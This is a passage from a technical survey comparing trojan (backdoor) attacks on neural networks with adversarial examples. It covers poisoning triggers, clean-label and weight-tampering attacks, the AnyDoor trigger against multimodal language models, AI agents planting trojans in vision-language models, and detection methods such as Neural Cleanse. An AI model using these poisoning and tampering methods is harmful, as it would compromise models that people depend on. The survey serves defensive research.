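Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested triggers blended into images on a face recognition network, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They assumed an attacker who knew neither the network nor its training data and could only add a few images to that data. They blended a pattern of random noise into 115 faces at 20% opacity, which people find hard to notice, and labelled them all as the same person. When they blended the pattern into test faces, the network named that person for 53.7% of them at 20% opacity and 97.4% at 50%.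 Accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

The attack was less subtle than one would expect from its poisoning rate of about 0.02%. The training set had an average of about 470 images per person, so the 115 images added under one name would typically make up a fifth of that person's images.

Chen and colleagues also used ordinary glasses as triggers. After they added 57 images with digitally drawn purple sunglasses to the training data, the sunglasses triggered the trojan about 90% of the time. Anyone can wear the glasses that trigger a trojan, whereas the eyeglass frames Sharif and colleagues designed for untampered networks needed colours computed for each wearer.

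Real glasses were less reliable as a trigger. Five volunteers wore a pair of black sunglasses, and to test each volunteer, the researchers trained the network on photographs of the other four plus some digital fakes. Two volunteers fooled the network from all five camera angles after it was trained on 40 poisoned images, but the other three still failed from at least one angle after 200.

A trojan's trigger can also be one specific photograph, rather than a pattern that can be added to many images. Chen and colleagues added five noisy copies of one photograph of a face to the training set, labeled with another person's name. In all ten trials, the network gave the wrong name to the photograph and to every new noisy copy of it, but no other photograph set off the trojan.

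### Filters and warps

A trigger can be an image filter, which changes the whole picture. *FaceHack* (2020) used face-editing filters as triggers, including one that adds wrinkles and other signs of age. This filter altered 88% of the image, yet the result was 94% similar to the original on a standard measure of perceived similarity. *TOP* (2021) notes that filter triggers are typically large in every ℓ<sub>p</sub> norm, so a search for small perturbations is badly suited to finding them.

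Filters have two drawbacks for an attacker. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that Gotham, a black and white Instagram filter, was harder to plant than its other triggers. Filters also cause some errors in models without a trojan, as *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes, so a filter trigger's success rate overstates the trojan's effect unless researchers subtract those errors. An attacker can also train a generator network to alter the pictures. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020) uses one that redraws each picture in a different style, with that style as the trigger.

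Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, left the colours alone and moved the pixels. They shifted the points of a coarse grid by small random amounts, then interpolated smoothly between them to get a displacement *M*(*u*) for every position *u*. The altered image is

$$x'(u) = x\big(u + M(u)\big)$$

The attacker uses the same *M* for every image. Pixel values can change a lot even when the picture looks almost unchanged. At a sharp edge between black and white, a half-pixel shift can change a value by half the full brightness range, which is about 16 times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

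Nguyen and Tran warped 10% of the training images and gave them the target label. The networks learned to respond to faint traces that warping leaves in the pixels rather than to the warp itself, which made the trojan easier to detect. To prevent this, they warped another 20% of the images with randomly disturbed versions of the warp and kept the correct labels. The networks then predicted the target label only for images with the exact warp.

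On CIFAR-10, the trojan worked on 99.6% of images, and the network's clean accuracy was 94.2%. The network still classified 93.6% of images correctly under other random warps. On a German traffic-sign dataset, the trojan worked on 98.8% of images, and clean accuracy was 99.0%.

People trying to tell altered images from originals were wrong 28.0% of the time for WaNet, whose trigger is a warp of the image, and at most 7.7% of the time for four older triggers. They caught 61% of the warped images, although Nguyen and Tran call the warp imperceptible.

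### A different trigger for every image

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed pattern with slight pixel changes that depend on the image. They trained an encoder, a network that makes these changes to hide a short text, which is the same for every image. They compared this trigger with a patch and a blended pattern on a 200-category subset of ImageNet, with a poisoning rate of 10% for each. A network without a trojan had an accuracy of 85.8% on clean images.

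| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Typical (root-mean-square) change, in brightness levels | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of 20 by 20 pixels | 85.9% | 99.7% | 13 | 236 |
| The same patch at low opacity | 85.1% | 95.8% | 1.3 | 23 |
| Hidden text | 85.5% | 99.5% | 11 | 83 |

Images with the hidden text look natural, but the text is not a small perturbation by the standards of adversarial attacks, which often change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. The faint patch changes the image much less by both measures of size, yet Li and colleagues found it easy to see on dark backgrounds.

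To use this trojan, the attacker has to run the encoder on each new image, which takes about 0.2 seconds. When Li and colleagues added the changes computed for one image to another, the success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on faces, probably because faces resemble one another. A trojan can therefore require a new computation for every input, as most adversarial attacks do. The encoder doesn't need the victim model, though. An encoder trained on faces worked 99.4% of the time on the ImageNet classifier.

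### Poisoned images with correct labels

In all these attacks, the poisoned images have the wrong labels, so someone looking through the training set might notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) adds that automatic filters often find such images more easily than other kinds of poison.

A clean-label attack poisons only images that already belong to the target category and leaves their labels alone. Adding a trigger to these images teaches the network little about the trigger, because the network can recognise the images without it. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, therefore first made the images harder to classify, using either an adversarial perturbation or a generative model. The network then has to rely on the trigger, which is easier to learn.

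Suppose the target is "cat" and a single-layer network already gives a picture of a cat with the trigger on it a score of 0.99. The error term for "cat" in the gradient is only −0.01, so training barely changes the weight from the trigger pixel. If the perturbation lowers the score to 0.10, the error term is −0.90 and the update is 90 times as large. After training, the attacker can put the trigger on a picture of a dog and get the answer "cat".

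According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate than attacks that can change labels, and still succeed less often. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022), however, poisons only 0.5% of the target category, or 0.05% of the whole training set, which would be 25 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. The attacker needs representative examples of the target category, whereas earlier clean-label attacks relied on knowledge of the entire training set.

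### Trojans made without training

An attacker can also set a network's weights by hand instead of through training. The threat model in "BadNets" already allowed this, and Gu and colleagues adjusted some weights this way. Before retraining a network for Swedish signs, they found the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplied those neurons' incoming weights by 20. This widened the gap between clean and triggered accuracy from 13 percentage points to 23, but lowered clean accuracy from 74.9% to 68.3%.

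Later attacks insert a trojan without training the model. The attack in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) needs no retraining on poisoned data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin change a model's weights directly and argue that this gives an attacker in the supply chain more freedom than poisoning does.

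AI agents can now put trojans into models. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small set of sample images and access to the weights of five open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Without any training, the agents planted triggers that worked on 93% to 100% of images in content moderation and 78% to 100% in reading text, with almost no loss of normal performance. Each run cost less than $30. The agents' own safety filters stopped one attempt.

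Other attacks alter a model that is already in use. *Deep-TROJ* (2024) describes one that changes blocks of weights without needing access to where the model was trained. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* reports success rates of up to 99.9% after flipping a single bit in a trained model.

To insert a trojan, an attacker needs to change the weights, or something that determines them, before the triggered input arrives. This can happen long after an honest training run has ended, so "training-time attack" describes data poisoning well but is too narrow to define a trojan. A buyer who had checked every training image would also have to check that the published weights are the ones that training produced, and even that wouldn't catch a bit flipped in memory after the model had been loaded.

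## Which differences between the two attacks are essential?

An attacker can plant a trojan after training has ended, and can find reusable, trigger-like patterns in a model that nobody has altered. Both facts blur the usual contrast between trojans and adversarial examples. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava (2020), in *ConFoc*, draw that contrast unusually sharply. They propose a defence that retrains a model to ignore colours and textures, and they limit it to trojans that meet four conditions:

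- C1: The altered inputs contain a trigger, unknown to the defender, that the attacker put into the model during training.
- C2: The tampered model classifies ordinary inputs normally.
- C3: Inputs with the trigger come from the same distribution as ordinary ones, so the trigger doesn't hide the object in the picture.
- C4: The attacker doesn't process the image after the camera has captured it, and has no access to the model at that stage.

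Some definitions of trojans exclude adversarial examples and adversarial patches because attackers use these only at test time and compute them by gradient descent on the victim model.

Only C1 separates the two attacks. The stickers that made a classifier without a trojan classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign satisfy the other three conditions. The classifier handled ordinary signs normally, the sign stayed recognisable, and nobody edited the photographs to add the stickers.

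Some trojans also fail the conditions. Blended patterns violate C4 because the attacker has to edit the image at test time, so Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava exclude them. One of the three trojans in their main tests uses a watermark that covers parts of the face, which they acknowledge violates C3. Their reason for excluding adversarial examples is also weak, because two of the three trojans come from "Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks", in which the attacker computes triggers by gradient descent on the victim model.

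The conditions sensibly define the scope of one defence, but they are too narrow to define trojans. Even C1 is too narrow unless the words "during training" are removed.

### Two searches over one loss

Both attacks try to make a model give the label *t* to an altered input. An adversarial attack keeps the weights fixed and searches for a perturbation:

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(\theta; x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

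A typical trojan attack keeps the trigger *k* fixed and searches for weights. If *x*<sub>k</sub> is the image *x* with the trigger on it, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta'; x, y) + L(\theta'; x_k, t)\big]$$

A trojan attack's training loss has one term that keeps the model accurate on ordinary images and another that makes the trigger work. An adversarial attack needs no term for ordinary images because it can't affect how the model classifies them.

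An attacker can also search for the trigger and the weights together. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of trojans by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes the general problem this way, with an added penalty for poisoned images that a person or program could detect. BadNets is the special case with only one permitted trigger and no such penalty.

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, extend the idea to cover adversarial examples:

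$$\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{T}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta'; x+\delta, t_x)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\theta') \le \beta$$

Here 𝒯 is the set of images that the attacker wants misclassified, and *t*<sub>x</sub> is the label the attacker wants for image *x*. *S* measures how far the new model's predictions on other images differ from the original model's. The budget ε limits the change to the input, and β limits the side effects of changing the model.

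| Restriction | Resulting attack |
|---|---|
| β = 0, one image | Adversarial example |
| ε = 0 | Poisoning that makes the model misclassify chosen, unaltered images |
| The same δ and target label for every image | Trojan |
| The same δ and target label for every image, β = 0 | Targeted universal perturbation |

Pang and colleagues list all of these except the universal perturbation, which follows from the trojan case. In this framework, a trojan trigger is a universal perturbation made by an attacker who may also change the model.

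### Testing the usual contrast

The table gives the two attacks as people usually describe them.

| | Adversarial example | Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach, and when | The input, at deployment | The model or its supply chain before deployment, then the input |
| Model access at test time | Weights, or many queries | None |
| Computation for each input | A new optimisation | None |
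| Who or what determines the pattern | The victim model | The attacker |
| Visibility | Too faint to notice | Visible but innocent-looking |
| Reuse on other inputs | No | Yes |
| Reuse on other models | Sometimes | Only on models with the same trojan |
| Success rate | Depends on the budget | Close to 100% |
| Clean accuracy | Unchanged | Slightly lower |

Most of these differences have exceptions. Someone can print a copy of the toaster patch without any computation or access to the model, and it works in many different scenes. The trojan that hides text in each image, however, needs a separate computation for every input. Its attacker still doesn't need the victim model at test time, but black-box adversarial attacks can also work without the model's weights, and transfer attacks can work without querying it.

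The pattern's origin is a better distinction, and Gao and colleagues make it central. They note that a trojan's trigger can be arbitrary, while a universal adversarial patch depends on the model. That describes what each attacker can do, but a trojan's maker may still choose to derive the pattern from the model. "Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks" does this, and Li and colleagues' survey describes another trojan attack whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, with a small ℓ2 norm to make it hard to see. A pattern produced by gradient descent could therefore belong to either attack.

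Visibility is not an essential difference between the two attacks. The toaster patch, an adversarial example, is an obvious sticker, while the trigger in WaNet, a trojan attack, is a slight warp of the whole picture.

Gao and colleagues also say that triggers usually succeed much more often than universal patches, especially when the attacker wants a particular label. That comparison is fair, but it covers only universal patterns. An attack fitted to a single image can be as reliable as a trojan. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the chosen label on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tested, while the blended noise trigger, at 20% opacity, worked on only 53.7% of faces. The success rate seems to depend mostly on how faint the pattern is and how many inputs it has to work on.

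Whether an attack works on other models also varies. Gao and colleagues note that adversarial examples can transfer between models trained for the same task, even when the architectures differ. A trigger normally has no effect on a model without the trojan, but if an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset, every model trained on it may acquire the same trojan.

The difference in clean accuracy follows only partly from the definitions. An adversarial attack leaves the weights alone, so it can't change clean accuracy. A trojan often lowers it slightly but doesn't have to. The BadNets network that classified every digit stamped with the trigger as the next digit up was at least as accurate on clean digits as a network without the trojan.

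The remaining difference is what the attacker needs access to, and when. Li and colleagues point out that even an attacker who supplies the finished model doesn't control how the deployed model receives its inputs. The attacker therefore has to get the trigger into those inputs by other means.

### A trojan in the linear classifier

A trojan can change one measure of robustness greatly and another hardly at all, as the linear classifier from earlier sections shows. The classifier has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means a correct answer, and one image scores +0.6. Suppose one input is 0 in every clean image, and an attacker changes its weight to −2.

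This leaves every clean score unchanged, as with the corner pixel in BadNets. When the attacker sets the pixel to 1, the score drops from +0.6 to −1.4. The trigger works on any image with a clean score below 2.

The table shows how far the image is from the decision boundary before and after the tampering.

| Norm | Honest classifier | With the trojan |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Just over 60 values | 1 value |
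| ℓ1 | 60 | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 | 1.08 | 0.289 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0195 | 0.0183 |

The ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The trojan raises this sum from 30.72 to 32.71, so the distance falls from 5.0 to 4.7 brightness levels. A buyer who tested the classifier with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget would see almost no difference from a clean one. An ℓ0 or ℓ1 attack would find the trigger immediately, because the gradient at the trigger pixel is 200 times as large as at any other.

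If someone ran an ℓ0 attack on this classifier without knowing about the trojan, the attack would return the trigger itself. The altered image would then be both the output of an adversarial attack and a triggered input, and no one could tell from the image alone which to call it.

The example also shows a weakness in the joint formulation. Pang and colleagues treat β = 0 as the case in which the attacker leaves the model alone, but they measure *S* by the model's answers on ordinary images. Here the trojan doesn't change those answers, so *S* is zero even though the attacker has changed the model. The two attacks must instead be distinguished by whether the attacker changes the weights, which may have no visible effect until the trigger appears.

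A network with a hidden layer can keep the trigger out of the gradient too. Suppose four pixel values are 0 in every clean image, and the attacker sets their ordinary weights to zero and adds a hidden unit that computes

$$h = \max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 - 3.5)$$

The network then subtracts 4*h* from the score. On a clean image, *h* is 0 and stays at 0 after any small change, so the gradient doesn't lead an attack to brighten these pixels. When all four are 1, *h* is 0.5 and the score drops by 2, again to −1.4. The tampering barely changes the ℓ∞ distance. An ℓ0 attack that follows the gradient would probably miss the trigger as well, although only four values need to change.

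### Changing the input and the model together

Pang and colleagues tested what an attacker gains by changing both the image and the model. Their algorithm alternates between running PGD on the image with the model fixed and retraining the model on its usual data mixed with copies of the altered image. It typically converges within 20 rounds.

The experiments covered four datasets, with 1,000 target images from each and a random target label for every image. Perturbation size is given as a share of what an attack on the input alone would need, and side effects on other images as a share of what an attack on the model alone would cause. On German traffic signs, when the attacker wanted the model to be 90% confident in the wrong label, allowing just 5% of the usual adversarial perturbation cut the side effects by more than 48%. The absolute reduction was tiny, because changing the model alone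 had lowered accuracy by only 0.27%.

Combining the two attacks produced a clearer gain in confidence. On photographs of skin lesions, with the change to the image and the effect on other inputs each held at 20% of its usual level, an adversarial attack alone reached an average confidence of about 0.25 in the target label. Changing only the model reached about 0.4, and doing both reached more than 0.8.

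The explanation that Pang and colleagues offer is geometric. To relabel one image by changing the model, the attacker has to push a bulge in the decision boundary out past that image, and any other images inside the bulge get the wrong label too. If the bulge is a shallow cap of a sphere in *d* dimensions, its volume is roughly proportional to

$$(\text{height})^{(d+1)/2}$$

In 50 dimensions, moving the image 5% of the way to the boundary reduces the height by 5% and the volume by 73%. This explains why a small perturbation helps so much, but it can't predict the size of the effect, because real images have thousands of dimensions, and there the same formula would predict almost no side effects.

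The method also improves ordinary trojans. "Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks" optimises the trigger first and then retrains the model, after which the trigger may no longer activate the neurons it was designed for. Alternating between optimising the trigger and retraining the model keeps them matched. On traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, this raised the attack success rate by 39 percentage points. So in practice, a trojan's maker has good reason to use the same gradient methods as an adversarial attacker.

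### A trigger that switches off robustness

In the trojans described so far, the trigger changes the model's answer directly. Liu, Khalil and colleagues designed AdvTrojan, a trojan whose trigger only makes the model easy to fool (*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, 2021). To change the answer, the attacker still has to add an adversarial perturbation.

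To build it, the attacker first trains an ordinary network *f*, which has no resistance to adversarial examples. A second network, with weights θ, then learns from four kinds of image:

$$L(\theta; x, y) + L(\theta; x+\delta, y) + L(\theta; x_k, f(x_k)) + L(\theta; x_k+\delta_f, f(x_k+\delta_f))$$

The perturbation δ attacks the new network, and δ<sub>f</sub> attacks *f*. The new network learns the correct label for both clean and perturbed images unless the trigger is present, in which case it learns to copy *f*, including *f*'s mistakes on perturbed images.

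The table gives the finished network's accuracy. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.2 for the clothing pictures and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Input | MNIST | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.07% | 82.13% | 89.29% |
| Perturbed, trigger in a random place | 90.79% | 69.80% | 39.82% |
| Perturbed, trigger in the right place | 1.27% | 2.49% | 0.27% |
| Perturbation from a separate ordinary network, trigger in the right place | 10.76% | 7.73% | 1.37% |

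Liu and colleagues report that the trigger alone does not affect accuracy. They call the network's resistance to ordinary attacks "fake robustness", because a buyer who tests the network with PGD would mistake it for an honestly trained robust one. But the network really is robust without the trigger, so the test can't expose the trojan.

AdvTrojan is a trojan by definition, since its maker has tampered with the model, but using it takes about as much work as an adversarial attack because every image needs its own perturbation. The attacker can compute these perturbations on a separate network, without access to the deployed one. Making the model output a particular wrong label is also harder than with an ordinary trojan. On CIFAR-10, the success rate ranged from 52% to 87%, depending on the target category.

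### A trojan planted while the model runs

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that tampers with the model only once it is running. The attacker has administrator rights on the computer, searches its memory for the model's weights and overwrites a few of them.

The attacker works out the new values beforehand on a copy of the model:

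1. Mix clean images with copies that carry the trigger and the target label.
2. Average the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight over all of these images.
3. In each chosen layer, select the weights with the largest average gradients.
4. Retrain only those weights and leave the rest as they were.

Changing 250 weights in each of four layers, about 0.002% of the total, was enough to implant a trojan in a CIFAR-10 network with 45.9 million parameters. The network then classified 92.8% of images containing the trigger as "dog", the target category, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 95.0% to 92.2%. Overwriting randomly placed blocks of the same size was less effective, with 82.5% success on triggered images and 89.0% accuracy on clean ones. The attack also needs little data. With 1% of the training set and up to 1,000 changed weights in every layer, it succeeded on 93.5%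 of triggered images and clean accuracy was 91.3%.

An attacker with that much control could simply inject code that replaces the model's answers. Costales and colleagues argue that a trojan is harder to investigate, because investigators can eventually work out what injected code does but may never work out what a few altered weights do. Altering weights is also less likely to crash the system than injecting code.

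This attack is a trojan because it alters the model's weights, even though the attacker does so after deployment rather than during the original training. Costales and colleagues also distinguish their attack from adversarial examples on this basis, noting that adversarial examples don't require the ability to modify the model.

### A trigger without a trojan

*Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, without changing a model's weights, an attacker can give it a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. Such behaviour seems like the most distinctive feature of a trojan. The attack, AnyDoor, targets models that answer written questions about images.

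The attacker adds one universal perturbation δ to every image the model sees. If *M*(*x*, *q*) is the model's answer to question *q* about image *x*, and *q*<sub>k</sub> is the question with a trigger word added, the attacker wants

$$M(x+\delta, q) = M(x, q) \quad \text{and} \quad M(x+\delta, q_k) = a$$

where *a* is a fixed answer of the attacker's choice. The perturbation does nothing obvious until someone uses the trigger word. Lu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could stick the pattern on a robot's camera and let a user activate it later by speaking to the robot. An ordinary adversarial attack sets up and activates its effect at the same moment, whereas AnyDoor separates the two, as a trojan does.

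The perturbations were optimised on 40 pairs of images and questions and tested on 200 others. Against LLaVA-1.5, an open model, a patterned frame six pixels wide produced the attacker's exact sentence for 89.5% of questions with the trigger word "SUDO". A perturbation of the whole image within an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255 did so for 52.5%. The trigger was not very precise, since "sudo" in lower case also worked 59.5% of the time.

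AnyDoor is less stealthy than most trojans. Without the trigger word, the model's answers under the frame attack scored 45.1 out of 100 against its answers to the unaltered images on BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases. Many answers had therefore at least changed their wording, though some may have kept their meaning.

A "test-time backdoor" is a universal adversarial perturbation whose effect depends on a second input. Despite its name, it isn't a trojan in the sense of a change to the model, and peeling the pattern off the camera removes it. The attacker can switch to a new trigger word by computing a new perturbation, whereas an attacker who planted a trojan would normally have to alter the model again.

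### What the definition requires

The one essential difference is that a trojan attack changes the model, while an adversarial attack changes only the input. A trojan attack therefore always needs two interventions, one to change the model and another to put the trigger in an input. It may also affect how the model treats other people's inputs, which an adversarial attack never does.

The other differences are typical but not essential. Trojans usually take less effort to use, work more reliably across many inputs, and let the attacker choose the pattern more freely, because the attacker has already made the model respond to it. These advantages explain why someone might plant a trojan, but an attack can have them without being one.

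In principle, one can tell the attacks apart by testing the same altered input on the untampered model. In the linear example, setting the trigger pixel to 1 changes the untampered classifier's score by only 0.01, so the trojan causes the error. The toaster patch, by contrast, fools a model that nobody has changed.

Some cases fall in between, such as filter triggers, which also cause some errors in untampered models. The comparison requires an untampered copy of the model, which someone who downloaded a finished model from a stranger usually doesn't have.

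## Can a planted trigger be told from one found by gradient descent?

A buyer who has no untampered copy of a model can still search it for triggers. The buyer has the weights and usually a few clean images, which is enough to run gradient descent on the input and look for a pattern that pushes every image to one label. But this search, called trigger inversion, also finds such patterns in models that nobody has altered.

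### How Neural Cleanse works

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this search into a test for trojans. They describe a trigger in the same way as the blended triggers of an earlier section, with a pattern *k* and a mask *m* that gives its opacity at each pixel. For each label *t*, they solve

$$\min_{m,\,k} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(\theta;\, (1-m)\,x + m\,k,\; t\big)\big] + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

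The first term falls as more clean images receive the label *t*, and the second keeps the mask small. The program adjusts λ as it runs so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

This is a universal adversarial attack. The main difference from the method behind the toaster patch is that the search also chooses the patch's shape and position, and penalizes its area. Both methods work on classifiers without trojans. Some mask will always work, because a mask can, at the extreme, replace the whole picture with a picture of the target. Finding a pattern that works is therefore not evidence of a trojan.

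Wang and colleagues look at the size of the mask instead. A planted trigger is a shortcut to one label, so the smallest mask for that label can't be larger than the trigger itself. The other labels have no shortcut and should need larger masks. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the size of the mask for label *t*, measured by its ℓ1 norm, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}\,|s - \text{median}(s)|}$$

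The constant makes the denominator equal to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a classifier has five labels with mask sizes of 12, 50, 55, 60 and 70. The median is 55 and the median deviation from it is 5, so the first label has an index of 43/7.41, or 5.8, and Neural Cleanse flags it. The last label has an index of 2.02, but it isn't flagged because its mask is larger than the median. The method assumes that most labels have no trojan. If most of them did, the median mask would be small too and none would stand out.

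The researchers tested six trojaned networks, four made with the BadNets method and two taken from "Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks". All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions all had one below 2.

| Trojaned network | Size of the planted trigger | Size of the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| BadNets, German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
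| BadNets, 1,283 faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| BadNets, 65 faces | 576 | 171 |
| Trojaning Attack, square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojaning Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

In the four BadNets networks, the triggers Neural Cleanse recovered were in the same place as the planted ones and looked roughly similar. In the other two networks, they were elsewhere, looked different and were much smaller. Every recovered trigger still worked on more than 97.5% of images, so Neural Cleanse can detect a trojan without finding the attacker's trigger.

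It also flagged labels that had no trojan, 23 of them in the network for 1,283 faces and one in the network with the square trigger. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a serious problem, because those labels are easier to attack than the rest and the user may want to know. But it means a flagged label doesn't prove that someone tampered with the network.

### Why the search finds planted triggers

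In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues found that trojans usually respond to many rough versions of their trigger. This tolerance helps gradient descent find the trigger, because a trojan that responded only to the exact trigger would leave little gradient to follow. They measure the tolerance by the trigger effective radius, which is the smallest change within the trigger area that stops the trigger from working, averaged over many images.

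The two trojans planted in the previous section's linear classifier show why the radius matters. The first gave one pixel a weight of −2. On an image with a clean score of 0.6, that pixel can fall from 1 to 0.3 before the trigger fails, so the radius is 0.7. The slope is the same at every brightness, so a gradient search finds this trigger from any starting point.

The other trojan used a hidden unit that responds only when four pixels add up to more than 3.5. Lowering each pixel by 0.0875 is enough to disable it, which gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.175. A search that starts from random values has a 1 in 384 chance of beginning where the gradient isn't zero.

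Zhu and colleagues measured the radius for ten kinds of trojan attack on CIFAR-10, training ten clean and ten trojaned networks for each. The larger the radius, the better Neural Cleanse separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones (*r*² = 0.60). This is only ten data points, but the result agrees with their proof for a simplified one-dimensional loss, which shows that a wider peak around the trigger makes a gradient search more likely to end there. They also found that a trojan often tolerates more noise on its trigger than the model does on the things it is supposed to recognise. Triggers tend to be simple shapes, which are easy to learn.

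However, a trojan doesn't have to be this tolerant. Zhu and colleagues show that an attacker can narrow the range of patterns a trojan responds to without making it less effective, and that trigger inversion then mostly fails. Trigger inversion has a good record so far, including winning methods in 9 of 11 rounds of the TrojAI competition, but that record partly reflects how people have chosen to plant trojans.

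### Triggers the attacker never made

If a trojan responds to many patterns, outsiders may be able to use it too. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, made working triggers for trojaned ImageNet classifiers without seeing the original trigger or any training data:

1. Put a denoising network in front of the classifier and average its answers over many noisy copies of the image. This makes the classifier harder to fool, so a successful attack has to make changes that people can see.
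2. Compute adversarial examples with a large ℓ2 budget, such as 20 or 60.
3. Look at the results for small areas of unusual colour.
4. Crop one of these areas, or fill a square with its colours, to make a new trigger.
5. Put the new trigger on other images and give them to the original classifier.

The table compares the planted trigger with the best alternative for each of six classifiers. The hidden-trigger attack, like the clean-label one, leaves the labels of poisoned images correct.

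| Attack | Categories | Planted trigger | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Two | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| BadNets | Many | 72.6% | 89.2% |
| Hidden trigger | Two | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Hidden trigger | Many | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| Clean label | Two | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| Clean label | Many | 59.0% | 67.9% |

The comparison slightly favors the alternatives, since it sets the best of several against a single planted trigger. But the alternatives clearly work, even when they don't look like the original. In one test, the planted trigger was black and white to match the pandas in the pictures, and it worked on 75.8% of images. Two noisy patches that looked nothing like it worked on 88.6% and 83.0%.

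The alternative triggers do seem to exploit the trojan, rather than being ordinary adversarial patches that would fool any classifier. When Sun and colleagues ran the same procedure on a clean ImageNet classifier, two of the resulting patches caused errors on only 8.0% and 1.8% of images. This doesn't show that clean classifiers are safe from patches in general, because the procedure searches for patches indirectly, whereas the toaster patch was optimised directly.

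A person has to pick out the suspicious area by eye. Sun and colleagues consider this an advantage because an attacker could design a trigger to fool an automatic selector.

They conclude that a poisoned classifier has no "secret" backdoor, because anyone with access to the classifier can attack it. Recovering the attacker's own trigger may not be enough to repair a model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that alternative triggers can still set off a trojan after the defender has trained the model to ignore the original one. The proposed explanation is that many inputs, including the planted trigger, can shift the network's internal features in the same direction.

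### Natural triggers

*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes cases in which Neural Cleanse returns a nearly perfect trigger for a label that nobody poisoned. The paper links these false triggers to universal adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the trigger that Neural Cleanse produced for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) call such weaknesses natural backdoors and argue that they are inevitable when two categories look alike. In a clean ImageNet model, they found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that resembles the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird. The patch made the model misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures. In Round 2 of TrojAI, some models had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A scanner looking for a trigger between the two categories found something very like the symbol and reported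 a trojan.

A strict limit on trigger size doesn't solve this. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner that ignores large triggers misses real trojans. But when Liu and colleagues let a scanner called ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

Their own method, EX-RAY, asks how a trigger works instead of how big it is. A natural trigger should work by adding features that already distinguish the target category from the victim category, and a planted one by some other route. EX-RAY first finds the smallest set of neurons in one layer whose values, when swapped between images of the two categories, also swap the classifier's answers. It then does the same for victim images with and without the suspicious trigger. If the masks *M*₁ and *M*₂ record how far each neuron belongs to the two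 sets, the trigger counts as natural when

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},\, M_{2,i}) > \beta \, \min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\; \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

so the overlap has to exceed a share β of the smaller set. (A trigger can also pass as natural if the two sets turn out to be interchangeable in use.)

On the Round 2 models, with ABS limited to triggers of 900 pixels, EX-RAY cut false alarms from 218 to 19 and raised overall accuracy from 71.0% to 88.3%. But ABS had correctly detected 254 of the 276 polygon trojans, and EX-RAY misclassified 56 of those as natural, leaving 198. Planted and natural triggers evidently differ on average but overlap a good deal.

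### The TrojAI patch experiment

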